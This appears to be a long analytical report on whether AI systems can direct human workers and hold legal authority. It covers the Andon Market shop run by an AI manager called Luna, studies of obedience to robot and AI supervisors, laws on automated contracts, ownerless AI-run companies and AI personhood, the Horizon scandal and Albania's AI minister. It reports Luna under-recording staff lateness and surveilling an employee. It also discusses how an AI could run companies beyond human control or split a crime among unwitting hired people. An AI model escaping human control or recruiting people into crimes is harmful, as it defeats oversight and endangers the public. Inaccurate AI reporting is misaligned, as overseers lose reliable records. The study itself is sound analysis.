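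Luna soon struggled as a manager. The day after the opening, it lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask whether someone could come in. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the 999 it didn't need on sale. In June, two doctors from a Boston hospital tried to buy mugs while Luna was offline. Nobody had authorised the attendant to take payment, so the purchase took about two weeks of emails. In Grossman and Hart's terms, the contract didn't cover the situation, and Luna, which alone had the right to decide what to do, was absent. A shop assistant with a human boss would probably have taken the money and explained later.

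Luna used the cameras to supervise the staff. It saw an employee looking at a phone during a quiet hour and, as Success reports, changed the employee handbook in response. Such monitoring should raise *q* because it takes an AI little effort. A human owner of a small gift shop is unlikely to watch hours of footage to check whether an assistant was using her phone.

The handbook also had a rule on lateness, and Luna's handling of it led to what the lab believes is the first dismissal of a human by an AI boss. Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?* sets out the rule and many of Luna's messages. Three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days could lead to a written warning, and further lateness to shorter hours or dismissal. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts and once opened the shop 68 minutes late on a Sunday, when nobody else was working. Luna had lost track of its own rule and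 excused each incident. When the employee promised to arrive at 10:45, Luna replied that this was no problem and asked the employee to drive safely, but the employee clocked in at 11:08. According to TechFeed, Luna formally recorded only 6 of the 17 late arrivals.

Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for the handbook. Luna found it and proposed a verbal warning because there was no earlier formal step on file. A human at the lab then told Luna that formal conversations with the employee had already taken place. According to Profile's *ИИ-агент впервые уволил человека*, a Russian account, this person also asked Luna to consider whether the shop was the right place for the employee. Lukas Petersson, one of the lab's founders, admitted that this was a leading question. Luna recommended parting ways with the employee, and people at the lab reviewed and carried out the recommendation.

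The Next Web reports that Luna issued warnings and arranged extra training for months, while Mint says that Luna gave no warning. Luna's message about the empty file supports Mint, and most likely people at the lab held the earlier conversations. The lab's announcement, which NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store* reproduces, gives repeated lateness as the reason for the dismissal and names Claude Opus 4.8 as the model. Some retellings give absence as the reason instead, and a satirical version with invented names is also circulating. The lab published the story on 14 August, but the dismissal may have happened earlier, since News Anyway describes a July incident as coming after it.

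In another exchange, the same employee ignored the rules by leaving the shop unattended, messaging to say they were stepping out and would be back soon. Luna replied, "STOP, please do not leave," and asked the employee to turn around, but the employee may not have read the message in time. The front-door camera then showed an empty shop with the door open and the sign lit. Luna could see the problem and record it for the lab, but it couldn't stand behind the counter or lock the door, and it had no second employee in the shop to ask.

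Luna needed human prompting to dismiss the employee, so the dismissal is not evidence that an AI can discipline its staff. The lab concedes in its own post, in a passage quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), that this was "a single event" and that "we had to remind her to act." Luna could observe lateness almost perfectly, since the employee had to clock in, but *q* in Shapiro and Stiglitz's condition is the chance of being caught *and dismissed*, and for months that chance was close to zero. At zero, no wage is high enough to make a self-interested worker turn up on time.

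The lab also replayed the dismissal with seven leading AI models and concluded that most of them would have done the same. If the replay included the leading question, their agreement says little about what they would have decided without it. The case is better evidence against the fear that AI managers will be harsh. Petersson thinks a human would have dismissed the employee much sooner, and the title of the lab's post calls AI bosses "slow to fire and quick to hire." The problem persisted with a newer model. In the July incident, with Claude Fable 5 in charge, an employee opened the shop 91 minutes late and Luna logged it as no issue.

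But a tendency to forgive seems much easier to change than a lack of hands. A short program could compare clock-in times with the rota and send a warning after the third late arrival. Petersson expects models to become more ruthless as companies train them to pursue goals. The failures at Andon Market are therefore good evidence about AI managers in 2026, but not about how much control a contract could give a better one.

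The staff's opinions are perhaps more useful for judging how people respond to an AI manager. One employee told Pirate Wires (2026) that the job was the easiest he had ever had. An employee in Profile's account was repelled by working for an AI, said he was there because he needed a job, and hoped the idea wouldn't spread. The two may be the same man. The dislike didn't stop anyone from doing the work, which was selling candles in a pleasant neighbourhood for guaranteed pay. The shop has made sales but no profit, and after five months its balance had fallen from $100,000 to $61,186.

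### Software that already gives orders

Millions of people already take instructions from software. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), an OECD study by Anna Milanez, Annikka Lemmens and Carla Ruggiu, surveyed managers at more than 6,000 firms in six countries about tools that instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. In the United States, 90% of firms used at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan.

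These numbers show that firms can run on automated instructions without most of their workers walking out. But they cover ordinary scheduling software as well as AI, and the respondents were managers. A driver who follows a route planner also knows he can call a human dispatcher. Managers who used the tools worried about unclear accountability, logic they couldn't easily follow, and too little protection for workers' health.

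Some workers may be obeying AI without knowing it. Wilkins reports in Futurism that six in ten of the 1,342 managers surveyed by ResumeBuilder said they had consulted a language model about major personnel decisions. A commercial survey like this could be quite inaccurate, but the practice it describes doesn't require anyone to change their attitudes, because workers still hear the decision from their usual manager.

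Amazon's warehouses are a closer example of the physical work at issue here. Colin Lecher reported for The Verge in 2019 that the company had dismissed about 300 people for low productivity at one Baltimore warehouse in little more than a year. A lawyer for Amazon had written that its system tracked each worker's rate and generated warnings and dismissals without input from supervisors, though Amazon said supervisors could override it. The workers lifted and packed boxes at a pace that software measured, and enough of them stayed or were replaced to keep the warehouse running. This is fairly strong evidence that an AI manager could direct employees in routine operation.

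The managers in between may obey as well. The Conversation describes the case of Ibrahim Diallo, whom a set of automated systems dismissed because a former manager hadn't renewed his contract on a new computer system. Diallo's managers could neither explain the dismissal nor overrule it. The systems involved no AI, and nobody had decided to get rid of him. People carried out the instructions without being persuaded or threatened, because the instructions had arrived in the usual way, from a database record of the kind they were used to acting on.

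Diallo's colleagues didn't object to the system until it made its mistake, but Wikipedia's editors objected to ClueBot, a program that undoes edits it classifies as vandalism, while they were still debating whether to approve it. Researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder studied the debate, which went on for weeks (University of Colorado Boulder, 2026). The bot was catching about 70% of the edits identified as vandalism, but editors didn't want a program that could overrule them. The developers refined its rules, limited its authority and created a formal way to challenge its judgements. The editors then accepted the bot on terms they had helped to set, though volunteers can insist on terms more easily than people who depend on their wages.

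### Experiments with AI supervisors

Testing whether people respond differently to an AI requires comparing people who get the same instructions from a human and from a machine. *The Janus Face of Artificial Intelligence Feedback* (Tong et al., 2021) came close to this comparison with a field experiment at a financial technology company. The experiment varied whether employees got performance feedback from an AI or from human managers, and which of the two they were told it came from. AI feedback improved performance because it was better feedback. Telling employees that it came from an AI lowered performance, though less so among long-serving employees.

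This fits the idea of a modest premium, because the employees who knew about the AI kept working, but less well. An AI-run company might accept that loss in return for better management, or hide the AI to avoid it, though any employee could then discover the secret.

*Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (Cormier et al., 2013) tested whether people obey direct orders from a robot. Twenty-seven people renamed image files by hand, a tedious task that could last 80 minutes, and either a human experimenter or a small humanoid robot urged them to continue when they wanted to stop. Twelve of the 14 people with the human (86%) finished, compared with 6 of the 13 with the robot (46%). The groups were tiny and the robot looked like a toy, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. The participants also had no job to lose, so the experiment measured the robot's authority without the wages that an employer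 would almost always use to back its orders.

A later experiment, *Obedience to Robot* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023), found no gap. Participants were told to press ten buttons that they believed gave another person electric shocks. A humanoid robot gave the orders to one group and a human experimenter gave them to the other, and 90% of each group pressed all ten buttons. With about 20 people per group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. The participants also knew that they were in a university laboratory, so they may have been obeying the scientists who had put the robot there, much as the attendants at Andon Market could think of themselves as working for Andon Labs.

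The largest set of experiments on AI supervisors, however, found that people complied less with unethical instructions from an AI supervisor than from a human one. *Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors* (Lanz, Briker and Gerpott, 2023) reports four experiments with 1,701 participants in total. The result was consistent across all four, including the last, which had real money at stake. People complied less partly because they attributed less of a mind to the AI. The effect differed for some groups, including people with a general tendency to comply without dissent.

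This is a problem for the premise about people's responses, because an unethical instruction lies at or beyond the edge of the zone of indifference. If the zone is smaller for an AI, the difference will appear in instructions to evict tenants or break strikes long before it appears in instructions to restock shelves. But participants in an online study lose little by refusing, and a bailiff with a mortgage may react differently. The AI could also pass its instruction through a human manager, which would bring people's responses closer to those of participants who were instructed by a human.

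People care less about whether a suggestion comes from a human or an AI when following it benefits them. Leib and colleagues, in *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2024), had 1,572 people roll a die in private and report the result, with higher reports earning more money. Advice that encouraged lying led to more lying, whether a human or an AI had written it and whether or not people knew which. The advice gave participants an excuse to do something that earned them money. In the study by Lanz and her colleagues, supervisors asked for something that people had reason to refuse, and the source did matter. This suggests that an AI manager could get more compliance with unpleasant requests by offering a bonus.

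All of these experiments put one person at a time in front of a supervisor, but workers in a dispute talk to each other. In 2019, the Washington television station WJLA reported that ride-hailing drivers at Reagan National Airport were coordinating to raise the fares set by an algorithmic manager. Several times a night, they all switched off their apps for a minute or two. The software could not distinguish this stoppage from a real shortage of drivers, so it raised fares, and the drivers switched their apps back on. An AI manager that read the drivers' messages could have detected the stoppage, but it would still have needed drivers to carry the passengers.

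## Who may sign, decide and give orders in law

Luna managed the attendants at Andon Market using authority delegated by Andon Labs, their legal employer. Whether an AI can use pay, contracts and lawful orders depends on how much authority people can delegate to it and how easily they can take it back.

### Why a signature works

The philosopher John Searle gave an influential account of institutional power in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995). He imagines a tribe that builds a wall around its territory. The wall keeps strangers out because they can't climb it. Over time it crumbles into a line of stones that anyone could step over, but the line still works as a border if people keep treating it as one.

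The power to sign for a company is what Searle calls a *status function*, a function that a person or thing can perform only because people collectively recognise its status. His formula is "X counts as Y in context C." For example, a director's signature on a contract to build a warehouse counts as the company's consent. The builder then has a right to payment and the company has a right to the warehouse, though the signature's physical properties create neither right. In *Making the Social World* (2010), Searle counts merely going along with an institution as recognition, so people need not approve of it.

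On this account, a thing needs neither strength nor a mind to carry a status. Stones can mark a border, and people often likewise treat a line of text from a purchasing system as a company's consent.

People also rarely judge each case from scratch. A bank clerk checks a signature against a rule, and the law supplies most of these rules, though this doesn't explain why officials accept the law itself. An AI that produces a document in the right form benefits because people already accept that form. But a legislature can change what counts as a valid document.

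People sometimes act on documents that have no legal force. If a builder pours a foundation on an invalid order, the foundation is still there, and the law only determines afterwards who owes him money. An AI can therefore get physical work done without any right to order it, at least until somebody checks whether the order is valid.

An AI can take part in a legal act in three ways:

- It can **prepare** a decision that a person adopts, as when it drafts a dismissal letter and a manager signs it.
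- It can make a decision that the law **attributes** to a person or an organisation, as when a shop's website accepts an order at 3 a.m. and the shop owes the customer the goods.
- It could hold rights **in its own name**, in which case the AI itself would own the warehouse and sue the builder.

### Contracts that software makes

Most US states dealt with automated contracts before modern AI existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, covers *electronic agents*, programs that someone uses to start or answer a transaction without a person reviewing each step. Two such programs can form a contract even if no human knew what they were doing, and a program can also form a contract with a human. If a company's AI orders 40 tonnes of steel and the mill's sales software accepts, the company owes the price even if nobody at either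 firm knew about the order.

An electronic agent isn't an agent in the usual legal sense. Unlike an estate agent, it has no legal duties of its own and its client can't sue it. The Act's drafters regarded the program as a tool whose user answers for the results, though they thought programs might one day act autonomously and left the courts room to adapt. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 likewise upholds these contracts only if the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. An AI with no owner or user could send the mill the same order, but nobody would be liable to pay for it.

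In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a bereaved customer that he could claim a discount after his flight. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay.

Attribution is harder when a contract's validity depends on what someone knew. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a program had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange reversed the trades as an obvious mistake. Most of the judges in Singapore's highest court looked at what the programmer knew, since the program followed fixed rules, and found that the exchange had no right to reverse the trades. An AI buyer might notice during a negotiation that a builder has left a zero off his price. No programmer would have known about the error, so it is unclear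 whose knowledge a court should consider.

### Companies with no human in control

In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), legal scholar Shawn Bayern proposed using a limited liability company to give an AI something close to rights in its own name. The owners of this US business form are called members and can write most of its internal rules.

1. A person founds a company and becomes its only member.
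2. She adopts an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever a certain program determines.
3. She transfers the program and some money to the company.
4. She resigns, which leaves the company with no members.

If the company survives her resignation, it is a legal person that no human controls. The company owns the program, which owns nothing itself but determines what the company does.

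A company without members may not survive, because many state laws dissolve it after 90 days. Bayern reads this as a default that the operating agreement can override. In a variation, two companies own each other so that neither runs out of members. In *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2019), Matthew Scherer disputes Bayern's reading. A court might well side with Scherer, because legislators who wrote a 90-day limit presumably didn't want ownerless companies to last forever.

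Lynn LoPucki accepted Bayern's mechanism in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) but feared its consequences. He expects companies without human controllers to do best in crime, because the state would have nobody to imprison. He also doubts that governments could stop them. Companies can move their registration to places with more favorable laws, states compete for registrations, and US authorities often don't know who controls the companies they register. Congress passed a law in 2021 requiring companies to report their owners, but the Treasury exempted domestic companies in 2025.

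An ownerless company would still need people. It couldn't easily pass a bank's checks, and US federal courts let a company appear only through a lawyer. A judge who discovered that the client had no owner could ask whether the company existed at all. The scheme therefore works better for a company that stays out of court, but such a company would be less able to enforce its contracts.

Delaware, where many large US companies register, may soon make it lawful for an AI to run a company. Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026) describes a draft bill for an "Artificial Intelligence Company" that could sign contracts, own property and go to court in its own name, with an AI as manager and no human directors or employees. The company would have to tell the businesses it deals with that it is autonomous. The legislature could take up the bill in January 2027.

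The company would still need a member, either a human or another company, to provide its capital. According to WHYY's *Legal experts question who’s liable as Delaware pursues AI-run companies idea*, the member would not owe the company's debts unless the member left the company short of capital or used it to commit fraud or break the law. The AI would have to keep a log of its activities, and the company could do any lawful business except banking.

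Critics have concentrated on the protection for members. James Comer, chair of the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor that the plan could shield powerful AI companies and their investors, according to TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*. WHYY quotes Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's secretary of state, as saying that the aim is to define who is liable. Both could be right, since a rule can make liability clear by assigning it to a company with very little money.

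Delaware would keep substantial control over AI-run companies. A committee of officials would decide which ones could join a 30-month trial, and the news site Arab48 reports that the authorities could suspend a company, revoke its status or ask a court to dissolve it. Even a company that had just won a lawsuit against its builder could lose its legal existence.

Argentina's bill requires a human administrator to oversee an automated company and makes the company liable for damage its AI causes, according to CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans*. This is more modest than the "non-human corporations" that President Javier Milei promised.

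### Laws against AI personhood

Other US legislators want to prevent AI from ever becoming a legal person. Idaho passed the first such law in 2022, according to the law review article *Legal Personhood of Potential People*. North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine states that have introduced or passed such bills. Its author, Tony Rost, objects that the bills settle the question permanently and lack expiry dates. The first objection is a bit strong, since a legislature can repeal a law, but an expiry date would force it to reconsider.

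In March 2026, Oklahoma's House of Representatives voted 94 to 2 to pass a bill that would prohibit AI personhood, but LegiList's *HB 3546* (2026) shows no action after 21 April. The sponsor, Cody Maynard, compared AI to a hammer in Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026). He wanted to stop companies from blaming AI for accidents such as a self-driving car crash. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports that a Kentucky representative proposed a similar law in September.

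*H. B. No. 469*, a bill pending in the Ohio General Assembly, would void any appointment of an AI as a company's officer, director or manager, and bar AI systems from owning property or bank accounts. Whatever an AI earned would belong to the person responsible for it, and its owner or user would be liable for any harm it caused.

This would block Bayern's scheme in Ohio, but it would leave an AI-run institution with most of what it needs. The company could still own the warehouse, and an AI could still choose the builder and draft the contract. The bill would require the company's owners to supervise the AI properly, but a court would have to decide afterwards whether they had.

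### The person who signs everything

An AI-run company can also use a human director who approves whatever the AI proposes. Delaware's corporation law requires every director to be a human, and UK law requires each company to have at least one human director. Neither law requires directors to come up with the proposals they approve. A supplier who receives a properly signed contract can normally rely on it, even if the director signs contracts in bulk without reading them.

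The director takes a risk. UK company law requires him to exercise independent judgment, and in *Re Barings plc (No 5)* (1999), decided after a trader destroyed Barings Bank, an English judge held that directors who delegate must still supervise. A careless director may have to compensate the company, or a court may ban him from running one. But these penalties come after the contract is signed and don't usually cancel it.

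Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, doubts that human approval will be much of a check. An AI may make hundreds of linked decisions, and having a person review them all would make the work very slow. Critical decisions are also hard to identify in advance. For example, sending an email is harmless unless it contains the company's secrets. People who supervise a system that is usually right also tend to stop looking closely.

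A director who never refuses to sign still has the power to refuse, which the AI lacks. If he stops signing, the AI can't lawfully replace him and has to persuade the owners to appoint someone else. One willing director may be much easier to find than 100 willing bricklayers, but a company with only one director can't sign anything while he refuses.

### Computer letters and automated public decisions

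A public body can exercise only the powers that the law gives it, so who made a decision matters more than it does in business. In 2014, for example, the Australian tax office sent a taxpayer named Pintarich a letter offering to settle his debt for about A$839,000, including an estimated interest charge. An official had produced the letter by typing some details into a template system. Pintarich paid, but the tax office then said that he still owed interest because nobody had decided to waive it.

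In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three judges agreed with the tax office that a letter it had sent was not a decision. They held that a decision normally requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it outwardly. The letter expressed a conclusion, but no official had reached it. Justice Kerr dissented, warning that automated systems were changing how governments make decisions. He thought it unfair for an official to disown such a letter because of what had been in the official's mind.

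The majority's test would be a serious obstacle to an AI-run agency, since a fully automated decision involves no human mental process. But parliaments can remove it. Australia's Migration Act already lets a minister arrange for a computer program to make certain decisions, and treats them as the minister's own. The case also involved a letter that didn't express what the official meant, so it doesn't show that courts would reject every decision an AI made as its agency intended.

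The European Union limits automated decisions about individuals more directly. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention and challenge the result. Laws that authorise such decisions must include suitable safeguards.

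A token signature may not be enough to avoid Article 22. European data protection authorities have advised that human involvement must be meaningful. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score from the German company SCHUFA is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to make a contract.

The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, including some used in employment, public benefits and policing. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the duties for high-risk systems will apply from December 2027 or August 2028. An AI could order steel for a warehouse without triggering either set of limits, but would probably face both if it decided which workers to dismiss.

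### When an AI hires someone who commits a crime

Contracts and decisions at least have a known company or agency behind them. Krook considers what happens if an AI agent hires people through an online marketplace and their combined work amounts to a crime. He mostly analyses English law, under which the AI can't be guilty because it isn't a legal person and can't have criminal intent.

English law has long dealt with criminals who use unwitting people to carry out their crimes. Krook cites the sixteenth-century case of *Saunders and Archer*, in which a man gave his wife a poisoned apple and she unknowingly passed it to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murder. The wife was an *innocent agent*, someone who carries out the act without the knowledge that would make them guilty.

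An AI could create many innocent agents by dividing a plan into harmless-looking jobs. In one of Krook's examples, separate people rent storage space, buy a backpack and buy tickets to a sporting event, and none of them knows that the jobs are part of a terrorist plot. A human who planned the crime would be to blame for it, but if the AI devised it while pursuing a lawful goal, the blame would fall on the AI, which no court can convict.

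Krook works through five scenarios. The AI itself is never liable, and his conclusions about everyone else are as follows.

| Scenario | User | Developer | Hired person |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI commits a crime while pursuing a lawful goal | Not liable | Not liable | Depends on knowledge |
| The user tells the AI to commit a crime | Liable | Possibly, for negligence | Depends on knowledge |
| Nobody can identify the user | Not liable | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
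| Several users give instructions | Depends on intent | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| AI agents direct other AI agents | Depends on intent | Very unlikely | Depends on knowledge |

Krook counts 20 outcomes, including those for the AI, and finds clear liability in one, possible liability in ten and none in nine. These numbers make the liability gap look larger than it is, because the AI accounts for five of the nine. In every scenario, a hired person who knew about the crime could be guilty. The gap is widest when the AI acted on its own initiative and kept its workers ignorant.

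The law may be more lenient on one point than Krook suggests. He relies on a test under which a person who joined in one crime could be guilty of a further crime that they merely foresaw. The UK Supreme Court abandoned that test in *R v Jogee* (2016) and treats foresight only as evidence of intent.

Krook would hold users and hired people strictly liable for commonly known risks, so a prosecutor would not have to prove intent. He rejects punishing the AI itself because a user could start another copy. Strict liability could make it more expensive for an AI to hire people. A courier who might go to prison for delivering a parcel would ask for more money or want to know what was in it.

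An AI-run company is easier to find than an anonymous user, but it may still be hard to convict. Krook notes that English law often judges a company by what its senior people knew. If an AI made the decision and the directors didn't know, the company might lack the guilty mind that many crimes require. Victims could still sue for damages, which often don't depend on intent.

### Horizon: from a software record to prison

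The British Post Office scandal shows how much force a computer's output can have without legal status. Subpostmasters run local branches under contract with the Post Office. From 1999, they kept their accounts on Horizon, a non-AI computer system built by Fujitsu. Faults in Horizon made money appear to be missing.

Suppose Horizon showed that a branch was £2,000 short. The subpostmaster's contract made her responsible for losses caused by her own error or carelessness, so the Post Office demanded the money. Its investigators treated the shortfall as evidence of theft or false accounting. Its lawyers could then prosecute her, since English law allows private prosecutions. Police arrested some subpostmasters, while others received a summons.

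The courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. Subpostmasters rarely had such evidence, because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the data. Many pleaded guilty to false accounting in the hope of avoiding prison. Once a judge had passed sentence, prison officers had no reason to ask about the software.

About 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted and convicted between 1999 and 2015 (Payne, 2025, *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*). City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system* also reports that about 1,000 were prosecuted, but says 50 to 60 of them were not convicted. Some 236 went to prison.

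The first volume of the public inquiry's report, published in July 2025, deals mainly with the harm to victims and their compensation. The inquiry's chairman, Sir Wyn Williams, found a real possibility that 13 people had killed themselves because of the scandal. He also found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original system could make errors. The Post Office nevertheless "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate." Williams left the question of blame for a later report.

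The convictions took far longer to correct than to obtain. The magazine Computer Weekly told the stories of seven subpostmasters in 2009. More than 500 eventually sued, and in December 2019 a High Court judge found that bugs in Horizon could have caused the shortfalls. Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* reports that the Post Office had spent over £100 million fighting the lawsuit. It settled for £58 million, most of which went on legal fees. Parliament overturned most of the remaining convictions in 2024. Two years later, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) still hadn't finished reviewing about 100 prosecutions of its own, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026).

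The Horizon software had no authority of its own. People used theirs to act on its figures, because investigators trusted the figures, lawyers trusted the investigators and judges trusted the computer. Any of them could have asked for better evidence, and eventually some judges did. But a subpostmaster prosecuted in 2005 faced the same prison sentence as she would have if the law had given the software the power to accuse her.

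An AI's mistakes might not get the same protection. The Post Office was defending figures that brought it money and preserved its reputation. In *Pintarich*, the tax office had the opposite interest and disowned a letter its computer had produced. Two cases don't establish a pattern, but they suggest that an institution's willingness to defend its software depends partly on who pays for the error.

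### Diella, Albania's AI minister

Albania gave an AI the title of minister, with much less practical effect. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, a virtual assistant from the government's online services platform, as the minister for public procurement. The Greek site Reporter.gr reported that he had announced Diella would manage and award all public tenders, and that the government had given no details of human oversight. The opposition called the appointment unconstitutional.

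The president's decree made Prime Minister Edi Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, Diella. Diella's title didn't change Albania's procurement law, under which the public body that needs a road or computers awards the contract and an official signs on its behalf. McGill International Review's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* reports that the government never planned to leave procurement to the AI alone.

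It's doubtful that Diella has decided any tenders. The Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, an undated government notice, reports the economy minister's target of bringing AI into procurement by autumn of the following year, which implies that AI wasn't yet part of the process when she spoke. 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reports that by November 2026 Diella was presenting a new system of centralised purchasing in a video message, but presenting a reform doesn't require any power to carry it out.

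ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports that authorities are investigating the agency that developed Diella for alleged bid-rigging. The allegation concerns people at the agency and doesn't show that Diella favoured anyone. But bidders who distrust those people have little reason to trust software the agency built and could alter.

Rama has since announced a second AI, Gjoni, to work on particular procurement processes. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* quotes his promise that "the process will not be closed off on Diella's screen" and that anyone with concerns can check it by hand. So far, Rama and his officials seem to have given Diella a title but kept the authority to award contracts. If they switched Diella off, they could probably keep buying roads and computers as before.

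## Why orders are obeyed and when obedience stops

If Edi Rama told Albania's officials to ignore Diella, they would almost certainly obey, though he couldn't physically force them all. His power depends on their willingness to treat him as prime minister. A company depends on the same kind of willingness when it goes to court. If an AI-run company wins a judgment against a builder who took its money and left, and the builder ignores the judgment, the court sends a bailiff. If the builder blocks the door, the bailiff calls the police. If the constable would rather stay out of it, her sergeant can discipline her, but only if he and his superiors are still following orders.

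Nobody else is there to compel the last enforcer in this chain. The fourth premise, that pay, contracts and orders are enough to replace or compel those who refuse, depends on why that enforcer obeys.

### Three answers to the regress

David Hume argues in *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741) that no ruler can rely on force alone, because the people he rules are always stronger than he is. A sultan might drive his harmless subjects like animals, but he has to lead his own guards by their opinions. The three opinions Hume has in mind are that the government is useful, that the ruler has a right to power, and that people have a right to their property.

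Hume treats reward and fear as secondary to belief. People look to a ruler for favours only if they think he is in charge or soon will be. A tyrant acting alone could hurt only the people within his reach, so the rest of his power must come from what people believe about him or what they think others believe.

If Hume is right that a ruler's own physical strength contributes little to his power, an AI without a body is hardly worse equipped than a tyrant. But his essay also gives reasons to doubt that a large budget could create authority where none existed. A rich class can go for ages without political power if the constitution gives it none, because the public wouldn't accept its claim to power. The British Crown could influence elections once every seven years, but Hume thought it would exhaust its revenue if it had to win people over for every vote.

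A rich class that already has a small share of power can gradually enlarge it, as Hume says the House of Commons did. An AI-run institution is closer to this position. A ministry might let an AI approve stationery orders, then road repairs, and a few years later the staffing of its regional offices, without asking anyone to accept a new ruler.

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that a gunman's order to a bank clerk to hand over money isn't law, even if the clerk obeys. According to Hart, a legal system needs most people to obey its ordinary rules, for whatever reason, and it needs officials to share a *rule of recognition*, a practice of treating certain things as sources of law. British officials, for example, treat acts of Parliament this way. The rule of recognition exists because judges, clerks and police officers apply it and criticise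 colleagues who don't, not because a higher law makes it valid.

In Hart's account, the regress ends with a group of people who hold one another to the same practice. The constable helps the bailiff because she treats the court's judgment as binding, and she expects her sergeant to do the same. She doesn't have to admire the court, since Hart allowed that officials might accept the system out of self-interest, habit or a wish to do as others do. Officials who dislike AI could therefore keep enforcing an AI-run company's contracts, as long as they still counted those contracts as valid.

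The economist Kaushik Basu assumes even less than Hart. In *The Republic of Beliefs*, a 2018 lecture, Basu considers an entrepreneur who will open a coal mine if the expected revenue exceeds the cost. The usual economic account of law treats a fine on coal mines as an extra cost, which may make him drop the plan. But a fine costs him nothing unless somebody collects it. Basu's theory therefore includes the inspector and the police as players in the same game, and passing a law doesn't change what any of them is able to do. In *The republic of beliefs*, a short video about his book, Basu (2019) explains that laws are only ink on paper until they change what people expect of one another.

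Suppose the entrepreneur expects the inspector to fine him, the inspector expects her superior to punish her if she doesn't, and the superior expects the same from the minister. Each does best by complying, given what the others will do. Economists call this an *equilibrium*. There is usually another equilibrium in which everyone ignores the law, and a successful law directs people to the first. Some laws and policies fail to do this. India sells subsidised grain to poor households through a public distribution system, but according to figures in Basu's lecture, 54% of the grain was diverted in 2004–05 and 43.9% in 2007–08.

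Hume and Basu disagree about what an AI would need in order to be obeyed. Basu's account implies that its orders could work even if nobody believed in its right to give them, as long as everyone expected everyone else to comply. Hume holds that people must believe in somebody's right to rule before rewards and threats have much effect. Basu's theory better explains why obedience can collapse suddenly, since expectations can change faster than convictions. It is worse at explaining why people settle on one set of orders when two claimants issue competing ones. Believing that one claimant is the rightful one would help them choose.

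### Legality, legitimacy and control

An order has *legality* if it satisfies the legal rules for giving it. Its *legitimacy* depends on the beliefs of the people expected to obey it, and *effective control* depends on whether they carry it out. An AI manager whose appointment at a hospital is legally invalid might still have effective control for years, because the nurses follow its rota and no one has checked the appointment against the statute.

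In *Economy and Society* (1922), the sociologist Max Weber defined domination as the probability that a given group of people will obey a command. He argued that people may see domination as legitimate because of tradition or a leader's extraordinary personal appeal. In a modern bureaucracy, they mostly do so because they believe that the rules are lawful and allow the holder of an office to give orders.

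An AI can't claim authority by inheritance, as a monarch can. It might acquire a personal following, as the users who demanded GPT-4o back suggest, but few people would do work such as repairing sewers out of fondness for a chatbot. Its best prospect is to hold an office or work for someone who does, since a clerk in Weber's bureaucracy obeys the office regardless of who holds it. But this kind of legitimacy depends on the holder's legal right to the office. If a court rules that an AI can't hold it, the clerk loses both her legal duty to obey and her main reason for thinking that she should.

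Weber also thought a ruler's staff mattered more than the public. A ruler can survive without legitimacy among his subjects if he and his administrators share strong enough interests. An AI-run water company might likewise cope much better with angry customers than with doubts among its engineers.

### A model of an official's choice

This simple model, invented for this report, illustrates how pay and doubt interact. An official receives an order and believes with probability *p* that whoever gave it will still be in charge when the consequences arrive. Her payoffs are as follows.

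- If the order stands, obeying pays *w* and refusing costs *c*. She might earn her salary by obeying, for example, and lose her job by refusing.
- If the order fails, obeying costs *d* and refusing costs nothing. The other side might prosecute her for having obeyed.

Obeying is worth *pw* − (1 − *p*)*d* on average, while refusing is worth −*pc*. She does at least as well by obeying when

*p* ≥ *d*/(*w* + *c* + *d*)

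The right-hand side is the lowest confidence at which she will obey.

| Situation | *w* | *c* | *d* | Confidence she needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Her pay stops | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0.60 |
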